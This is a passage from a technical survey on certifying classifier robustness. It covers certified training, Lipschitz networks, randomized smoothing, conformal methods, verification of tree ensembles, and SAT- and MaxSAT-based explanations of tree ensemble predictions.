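The best certified training methods use interval bounds, although these are much looser than CROWN's. De Palma and colleagues explain that tighter bounds tend to produce losses that are harder to minimise. For example, CROWN's rule for the lower line switches the slope abruptly between 0 and 1. If a neuron's input ranges from −1 to 1.01, the lower bound on its output is −1. If the range is −1 to 0.99, the bound is 0. A tiny change in the weights can therefore make the loss jump, and the training gradient does not reflect the jump. Interval bounds avoid this problem because they change continuously with the weights.

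Loose interval bounds also matter less during training than during verification, because a verifier has to take the weights as fixed, while training can change them to make the bounds fairly tight.

Looser bounds are not always better, however. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned several methods, including CROWN-IBP, which starts with tighter bounds and can shift to interval bounds during training. At radius 8/255, CROWN-IBP reached high certified accuracy only when the tighter bounds had almost no weight by the end of training. At 2/255, it did better when they kept more weight. The table shows one well-performing configuration of each method on CIFAR-10.

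| Method | Standard accuracy, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard accuracy, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds only | 71.4% | 55.5% | 52.6% | 35.1% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3% | 60.9% | 52.5% | 34.4% |
| SABR | 80.2% | 64.4% | 54.9% | 35.0% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% | 54.2% | 35.3% |

The newer methods are clearly better at the small radius, but at the large one, interval training, which dates from 2018, does about as well. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports only slightly higher accuracy there, 55.1% standard and 35.5% certified. SortNet, a network whose design limits how fast its output can change, has the best certified accuracy at this radius, 40.4%.

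### What provability costs

Kaulen and Hoos also develop CTRAIN, a software library for certified training. Kaulen used it to train six networks with MTL-IBP for a benchmark in the 2026 competition. Some of these networks' timeout rates appeared earlier, and the table adds the networks' accuracies, which Ladner and colleagues report for the same tests. The tests used 10,000 images per network and allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image.

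| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

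Classifiers trained only for accuracy can exceed 95% on CIFAR-10. Standard accuracy is more than ten percentage points lower for networks trained to be provable at 2/255, and almost forty points lower at 8/255.

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, which makes some comparisons between networks uncertain. At 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the normal one, but any image that timed out might still be robust. The share of images classified correctly and robustly is between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide network and between 66.0% and 72.6% for the normal one, so the wide network could be the more robust of the two.

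The benchmark has 60 queries, 18 of which had timed out in these tests. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20.

Verification can take much more computation than training. In experiments by Kaulen and colleagues, the search for good MTL-IBP settings at 2/255 took 300 training runs and 237 hours. Verifying the ten best networks with α,β-CROWN took 1,311 hours on an Nvidia H100 GPU, or more than five days per network. Lowering the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut the total to 208 hours. Certified accuracies fell somewhat, but nearly the same networks ranked highest. They therefore recommend developing networks that are quick to verify instead of spending ever more time on the last few images.

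Kaulen and colleagues also found that published results tend to be too optimistic, because researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. When the team tuned on separate images instead, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method.

Certified training has made less progress on ImageNet. The best variant that De Palma and colleagues tested had 22.7% standard accuracy and 13.3% certified accuracy on 64 × 64-pixel images at radius 1/255.

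### Changing the claim

Three other approaches can handle larger models. Two of them usually measure a perturbation by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all input values. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values between 0 and 1. A Euclidean radius of 1 allows one value to change from 0 to 1, or all of them to change by about 0.66/255. Covering every perturbation of up to 1/255 per value would require a Euclidean radius of 1.52. Certified accuracies for a Euclidean radius are therefore not directly comparable with those for a per-value limit.

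| Approach | Model with the guarantee | Inputs covered | Certainty | Runs of the model per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-bounded network | a specially designed network | all within the radius | proof | one |
| Randomized smoothing | a majority vote over noisy copies of the input | all within the radius | chosen confidence, such as 99.9% | thousands |
| Conformal method | any network | a chosen share of randomly drawn inputs | holds on average over random samples | hundreds or thousands |

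### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than L·d. If a classifier's scores have this property, a large lead for the top class guarantees robustness. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the certified radius for Euclidean distance as

(top score − second-highest score) / (√2·L).

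The radius formula divides by √2 because one score can fall while the other rises. With L = 1 and scores of 3.0 and 1.6, the radius is (3.0 − 1.6)/√2, or about 0.99. The guarantee is certain and requires only one run of the network, with no verifier.

L has to hold everywhere, which can make the radius very conservative. In the running example, y = 2·x1 when both neurons are on, so L = 2. At (−1, 0), y is 0 and the threshold is 1. Since there is only one output, the certified radius is (1 − 0)/2 = 0.5. The nearest inputs that flip the prediction are about 1.41 away. The formula does not account for the network being flat around the sample.

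For a deep network, the product of the layers' constants is a valid L, but after ordinary training it is usually so large that the radius is too small to be useful. Designers therefore make every layer 1-Lipschitz, for example by using orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths. Training then has to widen the correct class's lead without simply scaling up the weights.

Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant because they multiply together quantities that vary with the input. Some modified versions have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

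*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) extended this approach to networks with one and two billion parameters. Its training method moves each weight matrix directly from one orthogonal matrix to another, which takes at most five extra matrix multiplications per update. LipNeXt also replaces convolutions with shifts that move some features to neighbouring positions. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a single channel with wrap-around edges, a shift with an optional change of sign is the only convolution that preserves all distances.

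The table gives standard and certified accuracy on ImageNet. For LipNeXt, the two radii belong to separately trained networks.

| Network | Parameters | Radius 36/255 (0.14) | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet with generated training images | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
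| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

The larger LipNeXt has two billion parameters, over 14 times as many as VGG-16, the largest network in the verification competition, and its certificates take almost no extra computation. But doubling the parameters added only about one percentage point of certified accuracy at each radius. At the smaller radius, the larger LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of BRONet with generated images, a network 23 times smaller. In tests on 400 of the classes, widening the network steadily improved certified accuracy, but going from 64 to 128 layers did not.

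### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a smoothed classifier with a guarantee. The smoothed classifier runs the original on many copies of the input, each with different Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common answer. The original can be a black box of any size, but the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard formula in 2019. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability of the most likely class under the noise, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer is the same for every input within the Euclidean radius

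R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. If only pA is known, pB can be at most 1 − pA, and the formula becomes R = σ·Φ⁻¹(pA).

The proof uses the overlap between the noise around two nearby inputs. If a class has probability p at one input, then its probability at any input a distance d away is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), whatever the original classifier is. This bound is above one half when d is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p), so the class keeps its majority within that distance.

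In practice, pA has to be estimated from samples. Suppose σ = 0.5 and 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get the same class. With 99.9% confidence, pA is at least 0.989. Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15.

The 99.9% refers to the sampling, not to the perturbations. There is at most a 0.1% chance that unrepresentative samples produced a wrong certificate for this image. If the certificate is correct, no perturbation within the radius changes the smoothed classifier's answer. Over 10,000 images, up to ten certificates could be wrong on average.

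More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. A common remedy is to remove the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classification. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) describes such tests on ImageNet with BEiT-large, a pretrained transformer with 88.6% accuracy on ordinary images. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and co-authors combined a diffusion model with an existing classifier to reach 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5. LipNeXt reaches 41.2% at a radius less than a third as large. Smoothing therefore achieves much higher certified accuracy, but it takes thousands of runs per image and leaves a small chance of error.

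The denoiser can cause mistakes because its output differs from the images used to train the classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier on especially difficult cases of this mismatch. For handwritten digits, this raised certified accuracy at radius 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher certified accuracy with almost ten times less computation. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations measured by the sum of the absolute changes, certified accuracy at radius 3 rises from 29% to 81%. The method passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network, so its certificates are guarantees only if they also account for the approximation error. These figures therefore need more scrutiny than those from plain sampling.

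### Conformal methods

Conformal methods keep the original network, but their guarantees do not cover every input. They draw random samples from a chosen probability distribution over the input set, run the network on them, and use the sorted outputs to bound the output for a new sample from the same distribution.

With 999 samples, for example, the bound could be the 990th smallest output. A new sample is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so its output has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the bound. This probability is an average over all possible sets of 999 samples, and with an unlucky set, new outputs can exceed the bound more than 1% of the time. The argument makes no assumptions about the network, and the number of samples doesn't depend on its size, so 999 would also be enough for an ImageNet classifier with billions of parameters.

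The guarantee can hold even when the property is false. In the running example at radius 1.1, both inputs must also stay between −1 and 1, so the region measures 1.1 by 2. The two corners with counterexamples make up about 0.45% of it. On average, between four and five of the 999 samples would exceed the threshold of 1, and the 990th smallest would be at or below it about 98% of the time. The method would then correctly guarantee that at least 99% of random inputs get the prediction "low", even though the input (0.1, 1) does not.

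The verifier NNV includes a conformal method alongside its exact and approximate ones. In Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 competition, NNV's developers write that this method scales better to large networks and inputs but provides only probabilistic guarantees. It suits random disturbances such as sensor noise, provided the samples follow the same distribution as the real noise. It offers little protection against an attacker, who can search for the rare inputs that fail.

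## Verifying large tree ensembles

A tree ensemble has a constant score in each box of the input space, so verifying it means finding the worst combination of leaves that a single input can reach. The difficulty already appears with two boosted trees that test the same feature:

| | x1 ≤ 0.5 | x1 > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First tree | −1 | +2 |
| Second tree | +2 | −1 |
| Score | +1 | +1 |

Suppose the model answers "yes" when the score is positive. Adding each tree's lowest leaf gives a lower bound of −2, which cannot prove that the answer is always "yes". The true score is always +1, because no input reaches both low leaves. The bound of 4 in the running neural network example was too loose for the same reason.

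The sum of each tree's lowest leaf is a sound lower bound on the ensemble's output, even if no single input can reach all of those leaves, and computing it takes one pass through the trees. The methods below differ mainly in how they exclude these impossible combinations of leaves.

For local robustness, a verifier can first discard the leaves that the perturbed sample cannot reach. Suppose a leaf requires x1 > 3 and x2 ≤ 7. The sample (2, 9) reaches it only if x1 rises by more than 1 and x2 falls by at least 2, so the leaf is within reach at a perturbation radius of 2 but not at 1.5. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that a single traversal can check every leaf of a tree this way.

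### Trees in a mixed-integer solver

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turned 3-SAT formulas into trees to prove that verifying ensembles is hard. In the earlier formula, (p or q or r) and (not p or not q or r), each clause becomes one tree, which compares the clause's variables with 0.5. The one leaf of each tree where the clause is false has the value −2 (minus the number of clauses), and all the others have the value +1. If an input satisfies both clauses, the score is 2. If it violates either one, the score is at most −1. Deciding whether the score can be positive therefore decides whether the formula is satisfiable. The tree version needs no equivalent of the extra neurons that forced each input to 0 or 1 in the neural network version, because a threshold test has only two outcomes.

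The same paper gives an exact encoding for a mixed-integer solver. It has one switch for each distinct test in the ensemble and one variable for each leaf, which equals 1 if the input reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. In the two-tree example, both trees share a switch p, which is 1 when x1 ≤ 0.5. The score is

−p + 2(1 − p) + 2p − (1 − p) = 1,

whatever the value of p. If the second tree had its threshold at 0.6, it would need its own switch q. The encoding would then add the constraint p ≤ q, because any value that is at most 0.5 is also at most 0.6. The score becomes 1 + 3(q − p), which is still at least 1.

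Kantchelian and colleagues tested the encoding on models that distinguish the handwritten digits 2 and 6. For a model with 1,000 boosted trees of depth 4, the solver found the smallest change that flips the prediction for each of 100 images, and these changes were tiny. Boosted trees and random forests were the easiest to fool of the seven kinds of model compared, although they were among the most accurate.

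The team then trained a second model, also with 1,000 trees but of depth 6, and added altered images to the training data in every round. The solver had not finished after a day on a six-core machine. The number of trees cannot explain the difference, although the extra depth allows four times as many leaves per tree. The second model was much harder to fool by changing a few pixels, but easier to fool by making small changes to many.

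### Which leaves are compatible

Chen and colleagues turn the query into a graph problem. Every reachable leaf is a point, and a line joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. The two-tree example has four points and two lines, and the values of the leaves at the ends of each line add up to +1.

With K trees, the verifier looks for a clique, meaning K leaves, one per tree, that are all joined to each other. Pairwise overlap guarantees that some input reaches all K leaves at once, because the leaves are boxes. Each box covers an interval on each feature, and if every two intervals overlap, the largest lower limit is below the smallest upper limit, so they all share a point. The same is not true of circles, since three of them can overlap in pairs without a common point.

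For K trees with n leaves each and d features, listing all the cliques takes time on the order of n^K or (2Kn)^d, whichever is smaller. This is too slow for a large ensemble with many features, so the practical method merges the trees in small groups. It lists the compatible combinations within each group, treats each combination as a single new leaf, and adds up the groups' worst values. It can then merge the groups again. Merging the two trees in the example raises the bound from −2 to the exact value, +1. With more trees, the verifier can stop after any round and still have a sound bound.

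The table compares the average radius each method proved for ordinary boosted trees, with all features scaled between 0 and 1. The times are averages per sample.

| Dataset | Exact radius (mixed-integer) | Time | Radius from merging | Time | Radius from linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 0.028 | 355 s | 0.022 | 3.4 s | 0.005 |
| Particle collisions | 0.0028 | 68 min | 0.0022 | 1.3 s | 0.00035 |
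| Handwritten digits | 0.011 | 367 s | 0.011 | 5.1 s | 0.003 |
| Web spam | 0.00076 | 47 s | 0.0005 | 0.4 s | 0.0002 |

Merging proved robustness out to between two thirds and all of the exact radius, in a small fraction of the exact method's time. The linear relaxation, which lets the solver's binary variables take fractional values, proved only about an eighth to a quarter of the radius and was hardly faster than the exact method. On a digit classifier with 200 trees trained for robustness, merging gave a certified accuracy of 78% at radius 0.2 and took 12.6 seconds per image, while the mixed-integer solver took about ten minutes.

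### Best-first search with Veritas

Merging has a practical weakness: each round is much more expensive than the last, so the method often stalls after a few. Veritas, which Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, introduced, takes much smaller steps. It chooses leaves one tree at a time and always continues from the most promising partial choice. To find the lowest score in the two-tree example:

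1. Before choosing any leaf, add the lowest leaf of each tree. The estimate is −2.
2. Choose the first tree's −1 leaf. This requires x1 ≤ 0.5, so the second tree can only give +2, and the estimate rises to +1.
3. Choose the first tree's +2 leaf instead. The second tree can only give −1, so the estimate is again +1.

No partial choice now has an estimate below +1, so the score cannot be lower than +1. In general, the estimate adds the values of the leaves already chosen to the lowest compatible leaf value in each remaining tree. It never exceeds the true minimum for that partial choice, so if time runs out, the lowest estimate among the open choices is a sound lower bound on the score.

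Veritas can also look for concrete inputs during the search. To do so, it gives less weight to the estimate for the remaining trees, which favours nearly complete choices of leaves. Once it has a leaf for every tree, any input in the overlap of their boxes has exactly the resulting score. The search therefore gives upper and lower bounds on the true optimum, which move closer together as it continues.

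Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with merging on 8,640 random queries about ensembles of 25 to 500 trees, with depths from 3 to 8. The task in each query was to find the highest score within a box of inputs, with limits of 30 seconds and 4 GB of memory. Veritas found the exact answer three to five times as often as merging. On three of the four datasets, the gap between Veritas's two bounds was at most half of the upper bound in over 95% of cases. Merging achieved this in 3% to 11% of cases. A gap of that size can still leave a query undecided, and the gap tended to grow with the number and depth of the trees.

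Robustness queries are easier because a small change to the input can reach only a few leaves. For a digit classifier with 50 trees of depth 5, Veritas searched for the smallest change that would make the model score a particular wrong digit above the correct one. In 99% of 1,260 searches, it found a change and proved that no smaller one would work.

The same search works for two inputs at once, so Veritas can check fairness, for example by looking for the largest difference in score between two people who differ only in age. It can also expose strange behaviour over a wide range of inputs. In a model with 100 trees of depth 10 that predicts how many views a YouTube video will get, adding the words "album", "video" and "remix" to "epic" and "challenge" multiplied the prediction by almost 100,000.

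### More than two classes

Local robustness can be verified by comparing the predicted class with one other class at a time, but deciding whether an attacker can obtain a particular class requires checking whether that class can score higher than all the others at the same input.

*Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) gives an example with three trees that sort people into classes 0, 1 and 2. No input gets the prediction 0, but pairwise searches still find inputs where class 0 beats class 1 and inputs where it beats class 2. For a person aged 32 with a height of 175 cm and a body mass index of 20, the class scores are 15, 6 and 18, so class 0 beats class 1, but class 2 wins. At a height of 201 cm, the scores are 16, 20 and 8, so class 0 beats class 2, but class 1 wins.

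An extension of Veritas considers all the classes together. For each partial choice of leaves, it adds up the target class's highest reachable values, adds up each rival's lowest reachable values, and subtracts the largest rival total from the target's total. The result is an upper bound on the lead that the target class can achieve from that partial choice.

On six real datasets, pairwise comparison was inconclusive for 7% to 30% of the queries about a particular target class. The extended search, which considers all the classes at once, resolved all of these queries in about a second or less on average, but the ensembles were deliberately kept small enough to avoid timeouts. The largest had 520 boosted trees, 20 for each letter of the alphabet. For boosted trees, the extended search was usually much slower than pairwise comparison because each class has its own trees. For random forests,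 where the classes share the same trees, it was sometimes faster.

### Large-spread ensembles

Another approach is to train ensembles in which the impossible combinations never arise. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro et al., 2023) calls an ensemble large-spread if any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2ε apart. Thresholds within the same tree can be any distance apart. A perturbation of at most ε can move a feature's value only within an interval of length 2ε, so the value can cross thresholds in at most one tree.

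Suppose three trees vote, with thresholds at 10, 12 and 17 on one feature, and an attacker can change that feature by at most ε = 2. At the value 11, the attacker can flip the first tree's vote by lowering the value or the second tree's by raising it, but cannot do both. The thresholds 10 and 12 are too close together for a large-spread ensemble, but 12 and 17 are far enough apart because no value is within 2 of both.

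In a large-spread ensemble, attacks on different trees use different features, so an attacker can always combine them. If each feature may move by up to ε, the verifier only has to count the trees whose vote can flip, and the prediction is robust if they are fewer than half. For other measures of distance, the verifier sorts the trees by the size of the change needed to flip their vote and checks whether the attacker can flip a majority without exceeding the total change allowed. The running time grows as N + m log m for an ensemble with N nodes and m trees.

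For boosted trees, verification is even simpler when each feature has its own limit. The verifier adds up the values of the worst reachable leaf in every tree, as in the calculation that gave −2 at the start of this section, but now the result is exact. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) proves this and shows that the problem remains NP-hard if the limit applies to the total change instead. The attacker then has to divide a fixed amount of change among trees that require different amounts and affect the score differently. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items under a weight limit. A standard knapsack method works well in practice.

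Ordinary training almost never produces large-spread ensembles, because many trees reuse the same thresholds. For random forests, the 2023 method selects trees from a larger forest and shifts their thresholds until the thresholds are far enough apart. The method for boosted trees prevents each new tree from using thresholds too close to those of earlier trees.

The loss in accuracy depends on the data. The table gives results for forests of 101 trees with a maximum depth of 6, at the largest radius in the 2023 tests. A range means the verifier timed out on some samples.

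| Dataset | Radius | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Certified, ordinary | Certified, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| Malware | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

For digits, the restriction doesn't reduce accuracy and greatly improves certified accuracy. For web spam, it lowers accuracy by nine percentage points and raises certified accuracy by only one. The malware detector loses nine points even at the smallest radius tested, 0.005.

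Boosting seems to reduce the loss of accuracy. In the 2024 tests, accuracy did not fall when each feature had its own limit, and it fell by at most three points under other measures of distance. However, these tests did not include the malware data, on which the forests had lost the most accuracy.

Large-spread ensembles can be much faster to verify than ordinary ones. Calzavara and colleagues verified ordinary forests with SILVA, a tool that passes boxes of inputs through the trees (Ranzato and Zanella, *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, 2020). On the digit test set, SILVA took 14,448 seconds and up to 64 GB of memory, and it failed on 190 images. The verifier for large-spread forests took 129 seconds and 0.03 GB, with no failures. For boosted trees of equal size, verifying 500 clothing images at the largest radius took 4 seconds with the large-spread ensemble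 and 3,448 with the ordinary one. For boosted trees on digits, however, SILVA was as fast at the two larger radii and faster at the smallest, so ordinary ensembles are not always hard to verify.

### Comparison with neural networks

Verifiers for trees need no linear relaxation. Once a verifier has chosen a leaf in every tree, the score is exact, and checking that the leaves' boxes overlap only requires comparing numbers. In a ReLU network, a verifier that has fixed every neuron as on or off still has to solve a linear problem. But a tree ensemble's output changes in steps, so an attack has no useful gradient to follow, and finding counterexamples requires searching through the leaves or trying many inputs.

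The main obstacle to verifying tree ensembles is the number of combinations to check. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, a 2025 paper, reports verification times between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset, and finds that the time grows exponentially with model size. Random forests took about ten times as long as boosted trees, though differences in depth and number of trees may explain part of this. Forests trained to be robust were no faster to verify than ordinary ones, so robust training for trees does not automatically make proofs easier, although certified training for neural networks aims to.

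Recent work has also studied properties other than robustness around single samples. One is sensitivity, meaning whether changing only certain features can change the prediction. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) measures how sensitive an ensemble is. Experiments on sensitivity have used ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8.

Finding the lowest score is also useful for formal explanation. A sufficient reason guarantees the predicted class, but the model may be barely confident for some inputs the reason covers. In *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) compute the lowest confidence of boosted trees over all inputs the reason covers and find that it is often far below the confidence for the original sample.

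## Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations for tree ensembles

Explaining a tree ensemble's prediction takes the same kind of search as verifying the ensemble. With some features fixed, a solver looks for a compatible set of leaves that would produce a different class. If none exists, the fixed features are a sufficient reason; otherwise, the features left free are a contrastive explanation.

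### Definitions

Let f be the model, v the sample and c = f(v) the predicted class. A set S of features is a sufficient reason if

f(x) = c for every input x that agrees with v on all features in S.

A set Y of features is a contrastive explanation if

f(x) ≠ c for at least one input x that agrees with v on all features outside Y.

A set of either kind is minimal if no feature can be dropped from it. Many papers use the names AXp and CXp only for minimal sets.

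Consider a forest of three trees, where tree i reads only the binary feature xi and votes "yes" if it is 1. At the sample (1, 1, 1), fixing x1 and x2 guarantees two "yes" votes, so {x1, x2} is a sufficient reason. Fixing x1 alone is not enough, because the other two trees can outvote the first. The same holds for every pair, so there are three minimal sufficient reasons. Every pair is also a minimal contrastive explanation, since changing one feature leaves two "yes" votes and changing two leaves only one.

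At (1, 1, 0) the prediction is still "yes", but the two kinds of explanation differ. The only minimal sufficient reason is {x1, x2}. The minimal contrastive explanations are {x1} and {x2}, because losing either vote flips the result.

### The hitting-set duality

A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one element of each. The minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, trace this duality to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems. The proof has two steps:

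1. Suppose a sufficient reason S and a contrastive explanation Y had no feature in common. Then the features in Y could change the class while everything in S stayed fixed, which contradicts the sufficiency of S. So S hits every Y.
2. Suppose S hits every contrastive explanation. Then the features outside S do not include a whole contrastive explanation, so changing them cannot change the class. So S is sufficient.

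At (1, 1, 1), each pair overlaps every other pair, but a single feature misses the pair formed by the other two.

The duality also provides a way to find a minimum reason. Suppose the first tree's vote now counts double and "yes" needs a total of two. At (1, 1, 1) the minimal sufficient reasons are {x1} and {x2, x3}, and only {x1} is minimum. The loop that frees one feature at a time returns {x2, x3} if it starts with x1. A search based on hitting sets always finds the minimum:

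1. Start with the empty set. It is not sufficient, and the solver returns the counterexample (0, 0, 1), so {x1, x2} is a contrastive explanation.
2. Choose a smallest set that hits {x1, x2}, such as {x2}. The solver returns (0, 1, 0), which adds {x1, x3} to the list.
3. The smallest set that hits both is {x1}. It is sufficient, and no smaller set can be, because a sufficient reason has to hit everything on the list.

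This search takes more computation than the loop, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). It requires solving a hitting-set problem, and the list of contrastive explanations can grow exponentially. The smallest set may also not be the most useful. *Finding Minimum-Cost Explanations for Predictions made by Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom, 2023) instead minimises a cost function, which could, for example, penalise features that are hard to interpret.

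A single prediction can have a huge number of minimal reasons. If 101 equally weighted trees each read a different feature and all vote "yes", any 51 of those features form a minimal reason, so there are about 2 × 10^29 minimal reasons. A feature missing from one reason may therefore still be relevant.

### Random forests in a SAT solver

In a forest with majority voting, every vote counts the same, so a solver only has to count votes. Izza and Marques-Silva use this to write the whole query in propositional logic:

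1. The forest's thresholds divide each numeric feature into intervals, and each interval gets a true/false variable. The exact values do not matter, because inputs in the same intervals reach the same leaves.
2. Each path becomes a rule: if all its tests hold, the tree votes for the class at its leaf. Each tree casts exactly one vote.
3. A counting constraint requires some other class to win.
4. Further clauses fix the features in the candidate reason. If the solver finds no solution, the reason is sufficient.

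Their example is a forest of three trees that predicts heart disease for a patient with blocked arteries, chest pain, poor circulation and a weight of 70. With blocked arteries and chest pain fixed, the first tree always votes "yes". So does the third, which checks the arteries if circulation is good and chest pain if circulation is poor. These two votes are a majority, so the prediction stays the same whatever the patient's circulation and weight.

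Izza and Marques-Silva tested the method on a laptop with forests of 100 trees, between 3 and 8 levels deep, for 32 datasets. The average time per explanation was under a second on all but three datasets. The table compares the method with Anchor, which was built by the developers of LIME and searches for feature values that keep the prediction the same on most sampled inputs. The reason's length is the average number of features the loop kept.

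| Dataset | Features | Classes | Length of reason | Time | Anchor's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid disease | 21 | 3 | 2 | 0.13 s | 0.32 s |
| Letters | 16 | 26 | 8 | 1.61 s | 2.48 s |
| Spam | 57 | 2 | 18 | 0.11 s | 6.18 s |
| Ionosphere radar | 34 | 2 | 22 | 0.03 s | 12.43 s |
| Sonar | 60 | 2 | 36 | 0.09 s | 23.02 s |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 10 | 35 | 2.78 s | 28.15 s |

The exact method was faster than Anchor on 96% of the samples, even though Anchor offers no guarantee. Anchor did best on datasets with many classes and was faster on 30% of the letters.

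Scikit-learn's random forests, which many people use, average the trees' class probabilities, but Izza and Marques-Silva replaced this rule with majority voting for their tests. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) presents a single encoding that covers majority votes, weighted votes and boosted trees. The encoding can also find minimum reasons and check forests for fairness and robustness.

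### Boosted trees and MaxSAT

Boosted trees are harder to encode because their leaves hold real numbers, and the prediction depends on comparing sums. An SMT solver can handle the sums directly but is often slow. Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues (2022), in *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, turn the comparison into an optimisation problem. For each rival class, a MaxSAT solver finds the highest possible value of

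(rival's score) − (predicted class's score)

with the candidate features fixed. The rules for the trees are conditions that must hold, and the leaf values are weights on conditions that the solver tries to satisfy. If the maximum is negative for every rival, the candidate is a sufficient reason.

One example uses six small trees to classify irises, two for each of three species. For a flower with a petal length of 1.4 cm, the scores are 0.72 for setosa, −0.40 for versicolor and −0.42 for virginica. If petal length is fixed and the other features vary, setosa and virginica keep their scores, while versicolor's can rise to at most 0.64. Setosa still has the highest score, so petal length alone is a sufficient reason for the prediction.

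The loop makes many similar queries, so the solver saves the conflicts it finds and reuses them in later ones. It also stops as soon as it has determined whether the maximum is negative, without computing the exact value. In tests on 21 datasets, with 50 trees per class and depths of 3 or 4, the MaxSAT approach took 3.2 seconds per explanation on average, compared with 16.7 seconds for the SMT solver and 10.2 for Anchor. The gap was widest on hard models. For an ensemble of 550 trees with 11 classes, the SMT solver needed up to 25 minutes for one explanation, while MaxSAT needed at most 41 seconds.

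All these ensembles are fairly shallow. In *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva write that SAT and MaxSAT methods often fail to scale as trees become deeper and more numerous. They propose replacing tree ensembles with rule ensembles, which have a simpler structure.

### Cheaper reasons that may be longer

*Computing Abductive Explanations for Boosted Trees* (Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, 2023) avoids the hard search by treating each tree separately. According to documentation from CRIL, the French laboratory that developed the method, the chosen features must meet one condition when they are fixed. The lowest reachable leaf values in the predicted class's trees must add up to more than the highest reachable leaf values in any other class's trees. A tree-specific reason is a set of features that meets this condition and has no smaller subset that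 does.

This is the sound one-pass bound from the previous section, so the result is always sufficient and the loop finishes in polynomial time, but the result can contain unnecessary features when the worst leaves are incompatible. In the earlier example of two trees that both test x1, the score is +1 for every input, so the empty set is a sufficient reason. But the sum of the lowest leaves is −2, so the tree-specific reason keeps x1.

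A tree-specific reason is also a good starting point for finding a minimal reason. If the fast check has freed 40 of 57 features, an exact solver has to test only the remaining 17. Audemard and colleagues report that this reduces the computation on various datasets.

### Ranges instead of values

The explanation "petal length is 1.4 cm" applies to very few flowers. An inflated explanation replaces each fixed value with a range and guarantees that the model predicts the same class for every input within the ranges. In the iris model, the scores above do not change as long as petal length stays below 2.45 cm. At 2.45 cm, setosa's score drops to −0.42, and the model can predict versicolor. The inflated explanation is therefore the more general rule "petal length is below 2.45 cm".

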